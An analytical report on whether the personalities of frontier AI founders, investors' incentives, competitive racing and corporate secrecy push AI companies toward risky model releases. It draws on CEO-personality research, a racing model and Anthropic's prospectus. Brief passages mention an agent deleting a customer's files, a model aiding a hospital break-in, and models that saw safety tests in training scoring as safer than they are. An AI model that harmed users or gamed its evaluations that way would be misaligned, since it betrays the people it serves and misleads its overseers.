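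A chief executive normally needs the board's approval to take large risks. Fortune (2024) described research on how narcissistic chief executives win that approval, based on transcripts of board meetings at 88 public companies with 197 chief executives. According to the Strategic Management Society (2024), these leaders steered discussions of risky proposals towards optimism and, over the years, filled the board with sympathetic directors. Their boards then put more resources into risky strategies. The transcripts are good evidence of what people said in the meetings, but the researchers had to score narcissism indirectly, from pay, photographs and mentions of the chief executive's name.

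In a study covered by Board Agenda (2021), companies with narcissistic leaders had materially worse share-price returns but better scores for governance and for environmental and social performance. The researchers could not tell whether the leaders' own beliefs explained the better scores.

### Are founders more confident than hired managers?

*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founders who still ran large American companies with hired chief executives, using data from 2008 to 2012 on companies in the S&P 1500, a share index. It defined overconfidence as overrating one's abilities and prospects and underestimating risk. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and sounded more optimistic in calls with investors. They were also more likely to issue profit forecasts that turned out too high.

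The fourth measure was how executives handled stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, say $10. If the shares rise to $25, the executive can make $15 a share at once. The executive has a good reason to take the money, because their job and much of their wealth already depend on the company. An executive who keeps the option anyway probably thinks the shares are still undervalued. Founders were more likely to keep their options in this situation.

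The forecasts are the strongest of the four measures because the researchers could compare them with what happened. Lee and colleagues also found that investors seemed unaware of founders' extra optimism, which suggests they weren't correcting for it.

Many hired managers are just as confident as founders. The University of Iowa described a study of 3,300 chief executives in which 36 to 51 percent counted as overconfident each year. Overconfidence is therefore too common to explain much about any one chief executive. Chatterjee and Hambrick's 2011 study of computer companies also found that having founded the company did not predict a leader's narcissism score.

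Founders' optimism seems to go with more risk, but only of some kinds. Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, found that founder-led companies in the S&P 1500 had higher operational risk but lower financial risk than the rest. Founders may therefore take risks in running the business but finance it cautiously. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, which drew on a large survey of Chinese chief executives, also linked founders to more risk-taking. The link was weaker when the chief executive also chaired the board, which is evidence against the idea that founders take more risks simply because they have more power.

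Those founders ran established companies, but McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023) studied 25,214 founders of 21,187 start-ups in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*. They used a commercial IBM program to estimate the founders' personalities from the words in their tweets. They counted a start-up as successful if it was bought by another company, bought another company, or sold shares to the public. About 16 percent of the start-ups succeeded by this measure.

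Founders liked novelty more than employees did, were less modest and had more energy. A computer model given only estimates of these traits could tell founders from employees 82.5 percent of the time. But the researchers found six types of founder rather than a single entrepreneurial personality, and start-ups with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one. Both findings count against treating a company as the expression of one person's character.

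The 82.5 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the model may have learned only to recognise people who tweet to promote a company. The founders in that comparison had all raised more than $100,000, and the employees came from occupations that rarely produce founders. McCarthy and colleagues argue that personality must lead to success and not the other way round, because traits stay stable in adulthood. But they observed only tweets, not traits, and they acknowledge that a business failure can change how a founder writes. They also acknowledge that failed companies are less likely to appear in their database.

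The definition of success is a bigger problem for the argument about AI, because a start-up that hurt its customers and then sold itself to a larger company would count as a success.

The links between personality and results are also fairly small. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* puts the typical effect of broad traits on entrepreneurs' outcomes at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. With effects of that size, a randomly chosen successful founder would score higher on the trait than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 56 to 64 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the trait made no difference. An investor backing hundreds of founders might profit from that, but it is a poor basis for judging one person.

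### Product recalls

A product recall is closer to a safety decision than an acquisition or a share price is. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame. They studied 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees food, medicines and medical devices. They measured the share of each leader's pay that came in stock options over two years, then counted recalls in the following year. Companies whose leaders received a larger share of their pay in options had more recalls.

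Options reward executives when the share price rises but don't penalise them when it falls. If the $10 shares in the earlier example fell to $4, the executive with the option would lose nothing, while someone who had bought the shares would lose $6 on each. The researchers theorised that being paid in options makes chief executives favour aggressiveness over thoroughness, which leads to more mistakes in design and production. The study can't rule out that boards which wanted a more aggressive company chose both the pay and the executive.

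The link was strongest for chief executives who were new to the job, and founders were "more or less immune". Adam Wowak suggested that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. NC State's summary of the paper more cautiously describes the influence of options on founders as "weaker".

The finding is about how founders respond to one kind of pay, and it leaves open whether their products are safer. For example, hired managers might have recalls in 10 percent of years when they hold few options and 15 percent when they hold many, while founders have them in 20 percent of years either way. In that hypothetical case, options would make no difference to the founders' recall rate, but it would still be the highest.

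*When narcissistic CEOs meet power* (Byun and Al-Shammari, 2021) examines narcissism and product recalls at makers of packaged consumer goods from 2006 to 2013. Young narcissistic chief executives were more likely to have recalls than older ones. The effect of narcissism also varied with whether the leader's power came from a formal position or a large shareholding. These differences make it hard to give a single answer to whether narcissism causes recalls.

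*The Role of Personality in Product Recalls* (Gass, 2023) is a University of Cologne doctoral thesis on healthcare companies. One chapter, on 136 firms, compares leaders who mainly pursue gains with leaders who mainly try to avoid losses. Gass predicted that firms led by the first kind would release more new products and have more safety problems, and that firms led by the second would have fewer of both. He found strong support for three of these four predictions and partial support for the other. If that holds up, the benefits and dangers of a bold leader come from the same trait, so a company can't easily hire for the benefits without also getting the dangers.

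In a second chapter, Gass and his colleagues examined 1,573 recalls under 110 chief executives. Companies took an average of 80 days to announce a recall after learning of a defect. This delay is part of *d* + *f* in the earlier inequality. Chief executives who scored one standard deviation higher on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel anxious, announced recalls about 39 days sooner, a reduction of nearly 50 percent. For the faulty blood test, which causes $10,000 of harm a day, a recall 39 days sooner would prevent $390,000 of harm.

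This is the largest effect of personality on safety in any of these studies, but it should be treated with caution. Neuroticism had almost no correlation with the speed of recalls (0.01) until the researchers adjusted for other traits and company features. It also had a correlation of −0.86 with agreeableness, so the effects of the two traits are hard to separate. And because the analysis compared recalls within the same company, only changes of leader provided evidence about personality. The 110 chief executives worked at 79 companies, so the estimate depends on roughly 31 such changes.

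In the same analysis, chief executives who owned more of their company's shares tended to announce recalls later. In the main model, a stake about one percentage point larger was associated with a delay roughly 30 percent longer. The association was not statistically significant in some versions of the model, and the stakes were tiny by a founder's standards. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that owning a company makes a leader more protective of its customers.

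Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger because somebody has to decide to announce them. Carrier Management (2022) reported on a study of 25 years of recalls, which found that newly appointed chief executives were more likely to announce one. The researchers' explanation was that a new leader can blame the previous one. A company with few recalls may make safe products, or it may be slow to admit that they are unsafe. Similarly, an AI company that withdraws a model may have been careless before the release or careful afterwards.

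### Lawsuits and insider trading

The evidence against confident leaders is clearer for misconduct, although it is mostly about money. Suman Banerjee, a professor at the Stevens Institute of Technology, found that companies with very confident chief executives were 33 percent more likely to face shareholder lawsuits. A lawsuit is only an accusation, and shareholders often sue after a share price falls, which happens more often at companies that take bigger risks. But Banerjee thinks overconfident leaders also make public claims that the facts don't yet support. Holmes made such claims too, but she knew some of them were false.

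Smith School of Business' *When Narcissism is a CEOs Kryponite* describes research in which narcissistic chief executives traded an extra 5.4 percentage points of their firms' stock "opportunistically", meaning outside a regular yearly pattern. Such trades can be legal. The leaders' behaviour depended on more than temperament, since the effect was smaller among those with legal training. The researchers think that stronger oversight, including women on the audit committee, can reduce the effect.

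### Judging AI founders from a distance

Researchers could try to apply these methods to Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg. The first problem is that each measure has another possible explanation.

| What researchers measure | What they take it to show | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A large photograph in the annual report | Narcissism | The publicity staff wanted a familiar face |
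| Much higher pay than the next executive | Narcissism | The board was afraid of losing the chief executive |
| Keeping stock options for a long time | Overconfidence | The executive had good reason to expect growth |
| Few negative words on Twitter | Overconfidence | Somebody else wrote the posts |
| Few product recalls | Careful management | The company was slow to admit faults |

Chatterjee and Hambrick interviewed consultants who confirmed that chief executives have a lot of control over their publicity and pay, so the study's measures are better than they look. Mistakes about individuals also partly cancel out in a large sample, but not when the sample is one person. For example, a founder who owns a large part of a company may take a very small salary, and would score low on relative pay regardless of any self-regard. A private company may not publish an annual report with a photograph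 in it.

Chatterjee and Hambrick avoid the word "overconfident" because nobody can say that an executive has too much confidence in a decision without knowing the real odds, which are known for a coin toss but not for a particular business decision. It is also unfair to call executives overconfident when their decisions fail and courageous when they succeed. Lee and colleagues partly address this problem by looking at many forecasts, which can reveal a bias across a group. That check isn't available for a founder's single decision to release an AI model, where experts disagree widely about the chance of a disaster.

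It is hard to isolate the effect of a chief executive's character because boards and investors choose leaders who suit their plans. A board that wants to expand quickly may hire somebody bold, and the expansion then comes from the board's plan as much as from the new leader. Venture investors who want rapid growth may likewise fund bold founders, which makes the founder's influence hard to separate from theirs. A later change of leader can also reflect the board's wishes. In *Overconfident CEOs are more likely to get sued* (2018), Banerjee describes a "self-correcting system" in which newly hired chief executives were less likely to be overconfident. He adds that shareholders have to be willing to use their power. Other shareholders have little power at a company where the founder has most of the votes.

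Survivorship bias also affects this evidence. The founders in the S&P 1500 had already built very large companies and kept their jobs, and Lee and colleagues note that founders who can't adapt to running a big company may lose theirs. The leaders of the frontier AI companies are an even more selected group. Nobody can compare them with the equally bold people whose AI companies ran out of money, or with the cautious people who never started a company.

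Finally, five companies are too few for a statistical test. Suppose a researcher rates three of the five leaders as bold and two as cautious, and the two cautious ones turn out to run the two most careful companies. That match would happen by luck one time in ten, because there are only ten ways to choose two companies out of five. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the 0.13 between narcissism and risky spending, a researcher would need about 460 companies. The five companies also differ in their funding, products and ownership, any of which could explain a difference in safety.

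### Could boldness make a founder more careful?

Delaying a profitable model takes nerve, so a bold founder won't necessarily be reckless, although critics usually assume otherwise. The company gives up revenue immediately, competitors may get ahead, and if the delay works, nothing happens, so the founder can't prove that it was necessary. A hired manager who depends on the board's approval may find this harder than a founder who is used to ignoring doubters. Amodei took a risk when he left OpenAI to start a competitor, and he later called for the whole industry to slow its most powerful models.

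The research offers some support for the idea that a chief executive's character changes what a company does. If founders in the Notre Dame study responded less to stock options, it may be because they had other reasons for running their companies. Lee and colleagues mention a common view among scholars that founders think of their companies as "babies or legacies". Somebody who hopes to be remembered for a company has a reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy it, even if doing so hurts the next quarter's results.

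But confidence makes founders hold on to whatever they already believe. Holmes was confident enough to dismiss her own laboratory staff. The narcissistic executives in the 2011 study responded less than others to poor results. This could help a leader stick to a decision to delay a model when investors complain about lost sales, but it would be dangerous if the leader had decided to release a model and safety staff were bringing bad test results.

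Concern for the company and concern for the public can also lead to different decisions. A founder who wants to protect a life's work will try to avoid accidents that could ruin the company, but may also want to hide smaller ones. If the founder believes the company must stay ahead of less careful competitors, as VandeHei says Amodei does, the founder may release a model sooner to protect the company.

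## How does investors' money affect the choice between speed and caution?

A founder who wants to hold back a model needs someone to fund the delay. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and very few founders could pay that much themselves. Their investors may have more to gain from speed than they do, especially if those investors think like venture capitalists.

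Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail. A fund might put $5 million into each of 20 start-ups. If 16 fail completely, three return $10 million each and one returns $270 million, the fund triples its money. Without that one company, it would get back only $30 million of its $100 million.

A fund that invests $5 million in a start-up can't lose more than that, however badly the start-up does. If the start-up injures strangers, the fund doesn't normally have to compensate them, because shareholders risk only what they paid for their shares. A fund manager therefore has good reason to prefer a company with a small chance of becoming enormous to one with a good chance of becoming moderately successful.

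### When investors and the public want different things

Suppose an AI company has to choose between releasing a model now and testing it properly first. Suppose also that a company that fails is worth nothing. The numbers here are invented.

| | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company succeeds | 10% | 60% |
| Value of the company if it succeeds | $100 billion | $12 billion |
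| Chance of serious harm to other people | 20% | 1% |
| Cost of that harm | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| **Investors' expected gain** | **$10 billion** | **$7.2 billion** |
| Expected harm to other people | $6 billion | $0.3 billion |
| **Expected gain to society** | **$4 billion** | **$6.9 billion** |

Investors prefer an early release, but society would do better to wait. The last row leaves out what customers gain beyond the value of the company. If an early release were worth at least $2.9 billion more to them than a late one, releasing now would be best for everyone. Thierer thinks people overlook this kind of benefit.

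On these numbers, making the company pay for any harm doesn't change the investors' choice. Assume that the harm is equally likely whether the company succeeds or fails. If the company releases now, it fails nine times out of ten, and then it has nothing to pay with. If it succeeds, it faces a 20 percent chance of a $30 billion bill, so it is worth $94 billion on average instead of $100 billion. With a 10 percent chance of success, the investors' expected gain is $9.4 billion. If the company waits, the most it can lose is the $12 billion it is worth, and the investors' expected gain falls only slightly, to about $7.1 billion. They would still choose to release now, and the victims would on average recover a tenth of their losses. To change the investors' choice, the law would have to make them bear about half of the expected harm.

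Liability works better if the harm is tied to the company's success. A model may be dangerous because millions of people use it, in which case the company responsible will probably be rich enough to pay damages. If the harm happened every time the company succeeded, releasing now would be worth $7 billion to investors, and they would narrowly prefer to wait.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay what a court ordered. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer that the AI developers own together. In the example, an insurer that had to pay for all the harm would charge at least $6 billion to cover a release now and $0.3 billion to cover a later one. After paying those premiums, investors would expect $4 billion from releasing now and $6.9 billion from waiting, the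 same as society, so they would wait.

Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the research. A bigger problem is that insurers can run out of money too. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

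### Who persuades whom to gamble?

Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that founders are more likely to be cautious than the venture capitalists who fund them, although critics often assume that venture capitalists pick reckless founders. A fund with 20 companies can survive the failure of any one of them, but a founder may have nearly everything in a single company.

In their model, investors overcome this reluctance with an unspoken bargain. The founder agrees to a high-risk strategy, and in return investors let the founder sell some shares early if the company grows, keep the job if it struggles, and have an easier exit if it fails, for example through a sale to a larger company that mainly wants the staff. (Employees can also benefit from early sales, and OpenAI was arranging one for its staff in 2023.) Investors with a reputation for treating founders well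 can buy into good companies on better terms, but they supervise those companies less closely afterwards. In a summary of the article, *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance* (2023), the two professors write that venture capitalists "skip monitoring, indulge self-dealing, and push managers to take risks".

This would explain why, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder Friendly*, founders now own more of their companies, stay in charge for longer and more often control the board, and some funds have a policy of never removing a founder.

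If Broughman and Wansley are right, a founder's caution provides little protection, because investors will have offered the founder good reasons to gamble anyway. Their argument is compatible with the finding that founders of large companies are more optimistic than hired managers, since a founder can be sure that the company will do well and still not want to stake everything on it. Their article presents a theory about bargaining that explains why outsiders could end up bearing risks that nobody pays them for, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

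Legal scholars used to see venture capitalists mainly as supervisors, and studied the contracts that investors used to keep founders in check (Pollman, *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, 2025). Pollman's earlier article, *Startup Governance* (2019), describes a messier situation in which founders, investors, executives and employees have overlapping roles and want different things. Their conflicts multiply as a company grows and takes on more kinds of shareholder.

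Investors may therefore disagree about risk. Someone who backed Anthropic in 2021 has already made a fortune and could lose most of it in a scandal. Someone who bought shares in November 2026, when the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, can't hope for the hundredfold return that makes a venture fund's gambles worthwhile, because Anthropic would then be worth more than the world produces in a year. Shareholders like these stand to gain less than in the invented example and could lose much more.

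### The race between companies

Even patient investors have to consider what competitors will do in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known mathematical model of this problem. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

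A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a competitor wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a competitor's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader 0.2 ahead and *e* at 0.5. Let the leader's safety be *s*. If the other team accepts defeat, it can expect 0.5 × *s*. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2, and that is also roughly what it can then expect to get. Overtaking is worthwhile if

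*s* − 0.2 > 0.5 × *s*,

which is true whenever *s* is above 0.4. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most 0.4, and the chance of disaster is at least 60 percent. In general, the most safety the leader can afford is its lead divided by *e*, so with a lead of 0.5 it could afford to be perfectly safe.

More teams make a narrow lead more likely. The following figures use the model with *e* at 0.5, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a leader that is as safe as it can be without losing its lead.

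| Average chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Every team knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows it is 0.2 behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up. Without that information, it can't tell whether cutting safety a little will make it the winner, but it still knows that the cut makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

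In the earlier example, the investors left other people to bear the harm. The teams in this model take large risks even though they would suffer from a disaster themselves. Making companies share the harm might therefore not be enough to stop a race.

The model has a single race with a single winner, and it leaves out customers, courts and investors. Its teams can't learn from small accidents, agree on limits or inspect each other's work. The dangerous information in the model is about capability, so the result is not an argument against companies sharing their safety test results.

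### Who pays for frontier AI

Much of the money no longer comes from venture capital. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion. It placed another $26 billion privately with Google, Microsoft and five chip companies, including Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Amazon now owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent. State funds from Singapore and Qatar also joined a 2025 funding round.

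Some of these investors also sell Anthropic its computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to Hindustan Times' account of the prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amazon profits from that spending as well as from its shares in Anthropic, so it has an extra reason to want Anthropic to use more computing power.

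SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic, a competitor, has also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029.

OpenAI, whose backers include Microsoft and SoftBank, plans to go public in 2027. It has meanwhile been seeking private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The article cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI declined to comment. If the source is right, the launch helped OpenAI raise money, so critics could plausibly argue that funding affects release dates.

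Google and Meta mostly pay for AI out of their own profits, so they don't have to impress a new investor before each model. But they have begun to look for outside money too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned Google's plans to raise $80 billion for AI, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that both companies were seeking funds for data centres.

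### Do the models fit these companies?

Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* highlights that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Unlike the judgment-proof start-up, Anthropic could pay for the $30 billion accident in the example four times over, so the threat of a lawsuit should affect its decisions more than it would affect a small company's. Lawsuits don't provide the same protection against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company has. Anthropic is also in a much stronger financial position than Theranos was in late 2013, when Theranos had enough money for about seven weeks.

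Anthropic's bills are a more likely source of pressure. It has promised about $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year of 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. It has enough cash to survive a bad year, but it can't keep paying such large bills for long unless sales keep growing. The board would still have reason to worry about a long delay even if no shareholder complained.

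The racing model fits better in some ways. Companies publish their AI models' scores, so everyone has a fair idea of where competitors stand. Leads are also short. Yeni Şafak noted that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long. Enmity can also arise without spite. According to WGCU, Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they were concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. Anybody who believes that about a competitor will regard its victory as close to a disaster, and the racing model then predicts the same cuts to safety as it would if the competitors hated each other.

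Shared ownership should weaken this effect. Google makes money from its 13.7 percent stake if Anthropic wins, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These investors have less to lose from one company's delay than the company's own staff do. But the shares Anthropic sold in the private placement carry no votes, and the founders control just over half the votes on most matters. The investors with the most balanced interests therefore have little say over a launch.

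### What Anthropic told its shareholders about safety

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus listing the risks to investors. In Anthropic's, published on 26 October 2026, 93 of 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Length is weak evidence of concern, since lawyers add warnings to protect a company from lawsuits. The content is more useful because Anthropic had to describe safety as a business matter.

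Much of the evidence supports the critics. Anthropic admitted that its precautions might let less careful competitors improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak. In a draft filing reviewed by Reuters, the company called the returns on its safety spending unclear and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Anthropic had said earlier that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July.

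Yeni Şafak reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. On revenue of $17 billion a quarter, that would be about $150 million a day. Many customers would keep using the older model during a delay, so Anthropic would lose only part of this. If it lost even a tenth, each day of extra testing would cost $15 million. This daily loss is the company's own version of *b* in the earlier inequality, and a company can estimate it much more easily than the harm that testing might prevent.

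Other passages give investors a reason to want caution. Anthropic warned that a serious accident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business. Carelessness could therefore hurt the company responsible, but it could hurt the others too. A company that tests thoroughly pays for all of its testing but gets only part of the benefit, and an accident at a careless competitor can still ruin its reputation. That helps explain why Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down together. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and the company did release a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing.

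In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a Wharton professor who studies technology and entrepreneurship, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the document had little about the risks to everybody else and called for a second prospectus to cover them. A prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares, so the omission isn't dishonest, but it means nobody has to draw up a similar list for the public.

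### Was a for-profit company necessary?

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Musk sued Altman, the company and others, accusing them of betraying its non-profit purpose. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also said that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Musk presented himself in court as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

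The sums involved support Altman's view. No charity has raised close to the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had collected by June 2026. Anthropic is a for-profit company too, although its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. People who had worried about safety at OpenAI therefore came to much the same view about money as Altman when they founded Anthropic.

But Altman's argument assumes that OpenAI had to be at the frontier. A non-profit could have studied other companies' models, tested them or pressed for regulation with far less money. His argument works if safety depends on careful people building the most powerful systems before careless people do. Nearly everyone in the race can claim to be one of the careful people, and in the racing model each additional team tends to make the outcome worse. Even if OpenAI did need investors, it didn't necessarily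 have to accept whatever terms they preferred.

### Does competition make models safer?

Contrary to critics, Zuckerberg thinks competition makes AI companies more careful. In a September 2026 post, he argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so companies have "a strong natural incentive" to make models behave (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He added that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, similarly held that a company should pause if it finds that a product isn't safe, and otherwise run as fast as it can.

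Zuckerberg is right about an important class of faults, the ones customers notice. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may leave. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, and investors still paid more for its shares than it had first asked, so a reputation for caution doesn't deter them.

His argument is much weaker when the victim isn't the customer. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal gets what he wanted, and the hospital can't respond by switching to a competitor. Trout similarly argues that market forces provide some discipline against accidents that hurt a product's users, but too little against catastrophes that hurt other people. Customers may also fail to notice a fault that appears only when a model works unsupervised for days.

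*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways of using human feedback to train models, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Only one paper involved deliberately building small examples of deceptive AI to study, and none dealt with the dangers of many AI systems interacting. This roughly fits Zuckerberg's theory, which predicts the most work where customers benefit, but it also shows how much customers' demands can leave out. The evidence is limited because companies don't publish everything, a count of papers doesn't measure their quality, and the companies' priorities may have changed since 2024.

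### Evidence that could settle the argument

Share prices will soon provide a better test. SpaceX's shares have traded since June 2026 and Anthropic's since 19 November, so researchers can begin to compare how shares move when a company delays a model for safety reasons and when it has an accident. If Zuckerberg is right, a delay should cost shareholders little and an accident a lot. Accidents that hurt only outsiders will be the most informative. If the shares barely move after one of these but fall sharply after a delay, investors are rewarding the behaviour that critics describe. Too few such events have happened to draw a conclusion, and SpaceX's share price is a poor guide to xAI because it also reflects the rocket business.

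Share prices show what investors want, but not whether executives act on it. Finding that out would require emails and board minutes from before a launch, to see whether a funding round or a competitor's announcement changed the date and whether anyone had asked for more testing. If OpenAI approached investors on terms that kept the non-profit's limits and they refused, those refusals would support Altman's claim far better than the size of the sums OpenAI raised later.

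## What do AI companies keep secret, and does secrecy hide safety problems?

Outsiders rarely see the emails and board minutes from before a launch, so they have to judge frontier AI companies mainly by what the companies publish. The companies often keep four things secret, and withholding each one can protect a different safety decision from criticism.

| What the company keeps secret | Who doesn't find out | Decision that escapes scrutiny |
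|---|---|---|
| How it trains its models, and on what data | Competitors, copyright holders, independent researchers | How much computing power to spend on safety |
| What its safety tests found | Customers, governments, the public | Whether to release a model |
| What has gone wrong | Victims, regulators, other developers | Whether to restrict a model or pause its training |
| What its staff know and think | Regulators, journalists, sometimes the board | Whether to overrule a warning |

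Theranos hid the equivalent of all four, and its secrecy concealed a dangerous fault. A frontier AI company, by contrast, may be open about one of these things and very secretive about another.

### Scoring the companies' openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their leading models. A company gets a point for each of 100 items it discloses well enough. Of these, 34 are about the data, labour and computing that go into a model, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about how people use it. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

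The final average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

The sharp fall in scores since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers made the index harder and kept only 9 of the 100 items the same. The drop in participation is better evidence that companies have become less open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Anthropic was one of those that stopped, so the team had to gather information about it from public sources.

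The total score is also a weak measure of safety, because only five items cover a model's risks and five more cover the safeguards built into it. This table shows the share of available points the five frontier companies got in four areas.

| | Sources of training data | Computing used | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
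| Meta | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed nothing about their computing but the most about risks and safeguards. Meta, which let anyone download the model it was scored on, did almost the reverse. Secrecy about training is therefore a poor guide to secrecy about safety. The scores also don't fit the theory that outside investors make companies hide dangers. Google and Meta pay for most of their AI out of profits, yet they disclosed less about risks than Anthropic and OpenAI. But each of the last two columns covers only five items, so the difference between 60 and 20 percent is two items.

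Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released their models. Wan and colleagues think this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, while publishing a risk could help somebody sue the company.

Secrecy about training can still hide a safety problem. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much of its test material was also in its training data, and a model that has seen a safety test in training may look safer than it is. Few companies publish their training code either, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) points out that this makes it harder for outsiders to examine training methods or find weaknesses.

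### Late and missing system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and their results. Google calls this a model card, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing one. Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and Fortune (2025) reported that the omission appeared to break that promise.

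Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to the campaign group PauseAI. TIME reported that the first model card came 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests, and that more detail followed on 28 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first version "meager". Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

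In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Fortune, 2025). They complained, among other things, that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google then told TIME that the institute was among its testers. Google apparently lost nothing by confirming this, so it is hard to see why it had refused.

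Millions of people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro before anyone outside Google could read about its tests. The model may have been perfectly safe, but nobody could challenge the decision to release it until it was too late to matter. Calling the release experimental didn't reduce any danger to users.

OpenAI said it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. That is a better reason than Google's, since a model weaker than those already on sale probably adds little danger. However, OpenAI alone decided whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model. Google said it would publish a fuller report once per model family, and Bankston worried that this would leave out specialised versions, which can behave very differently from the original.

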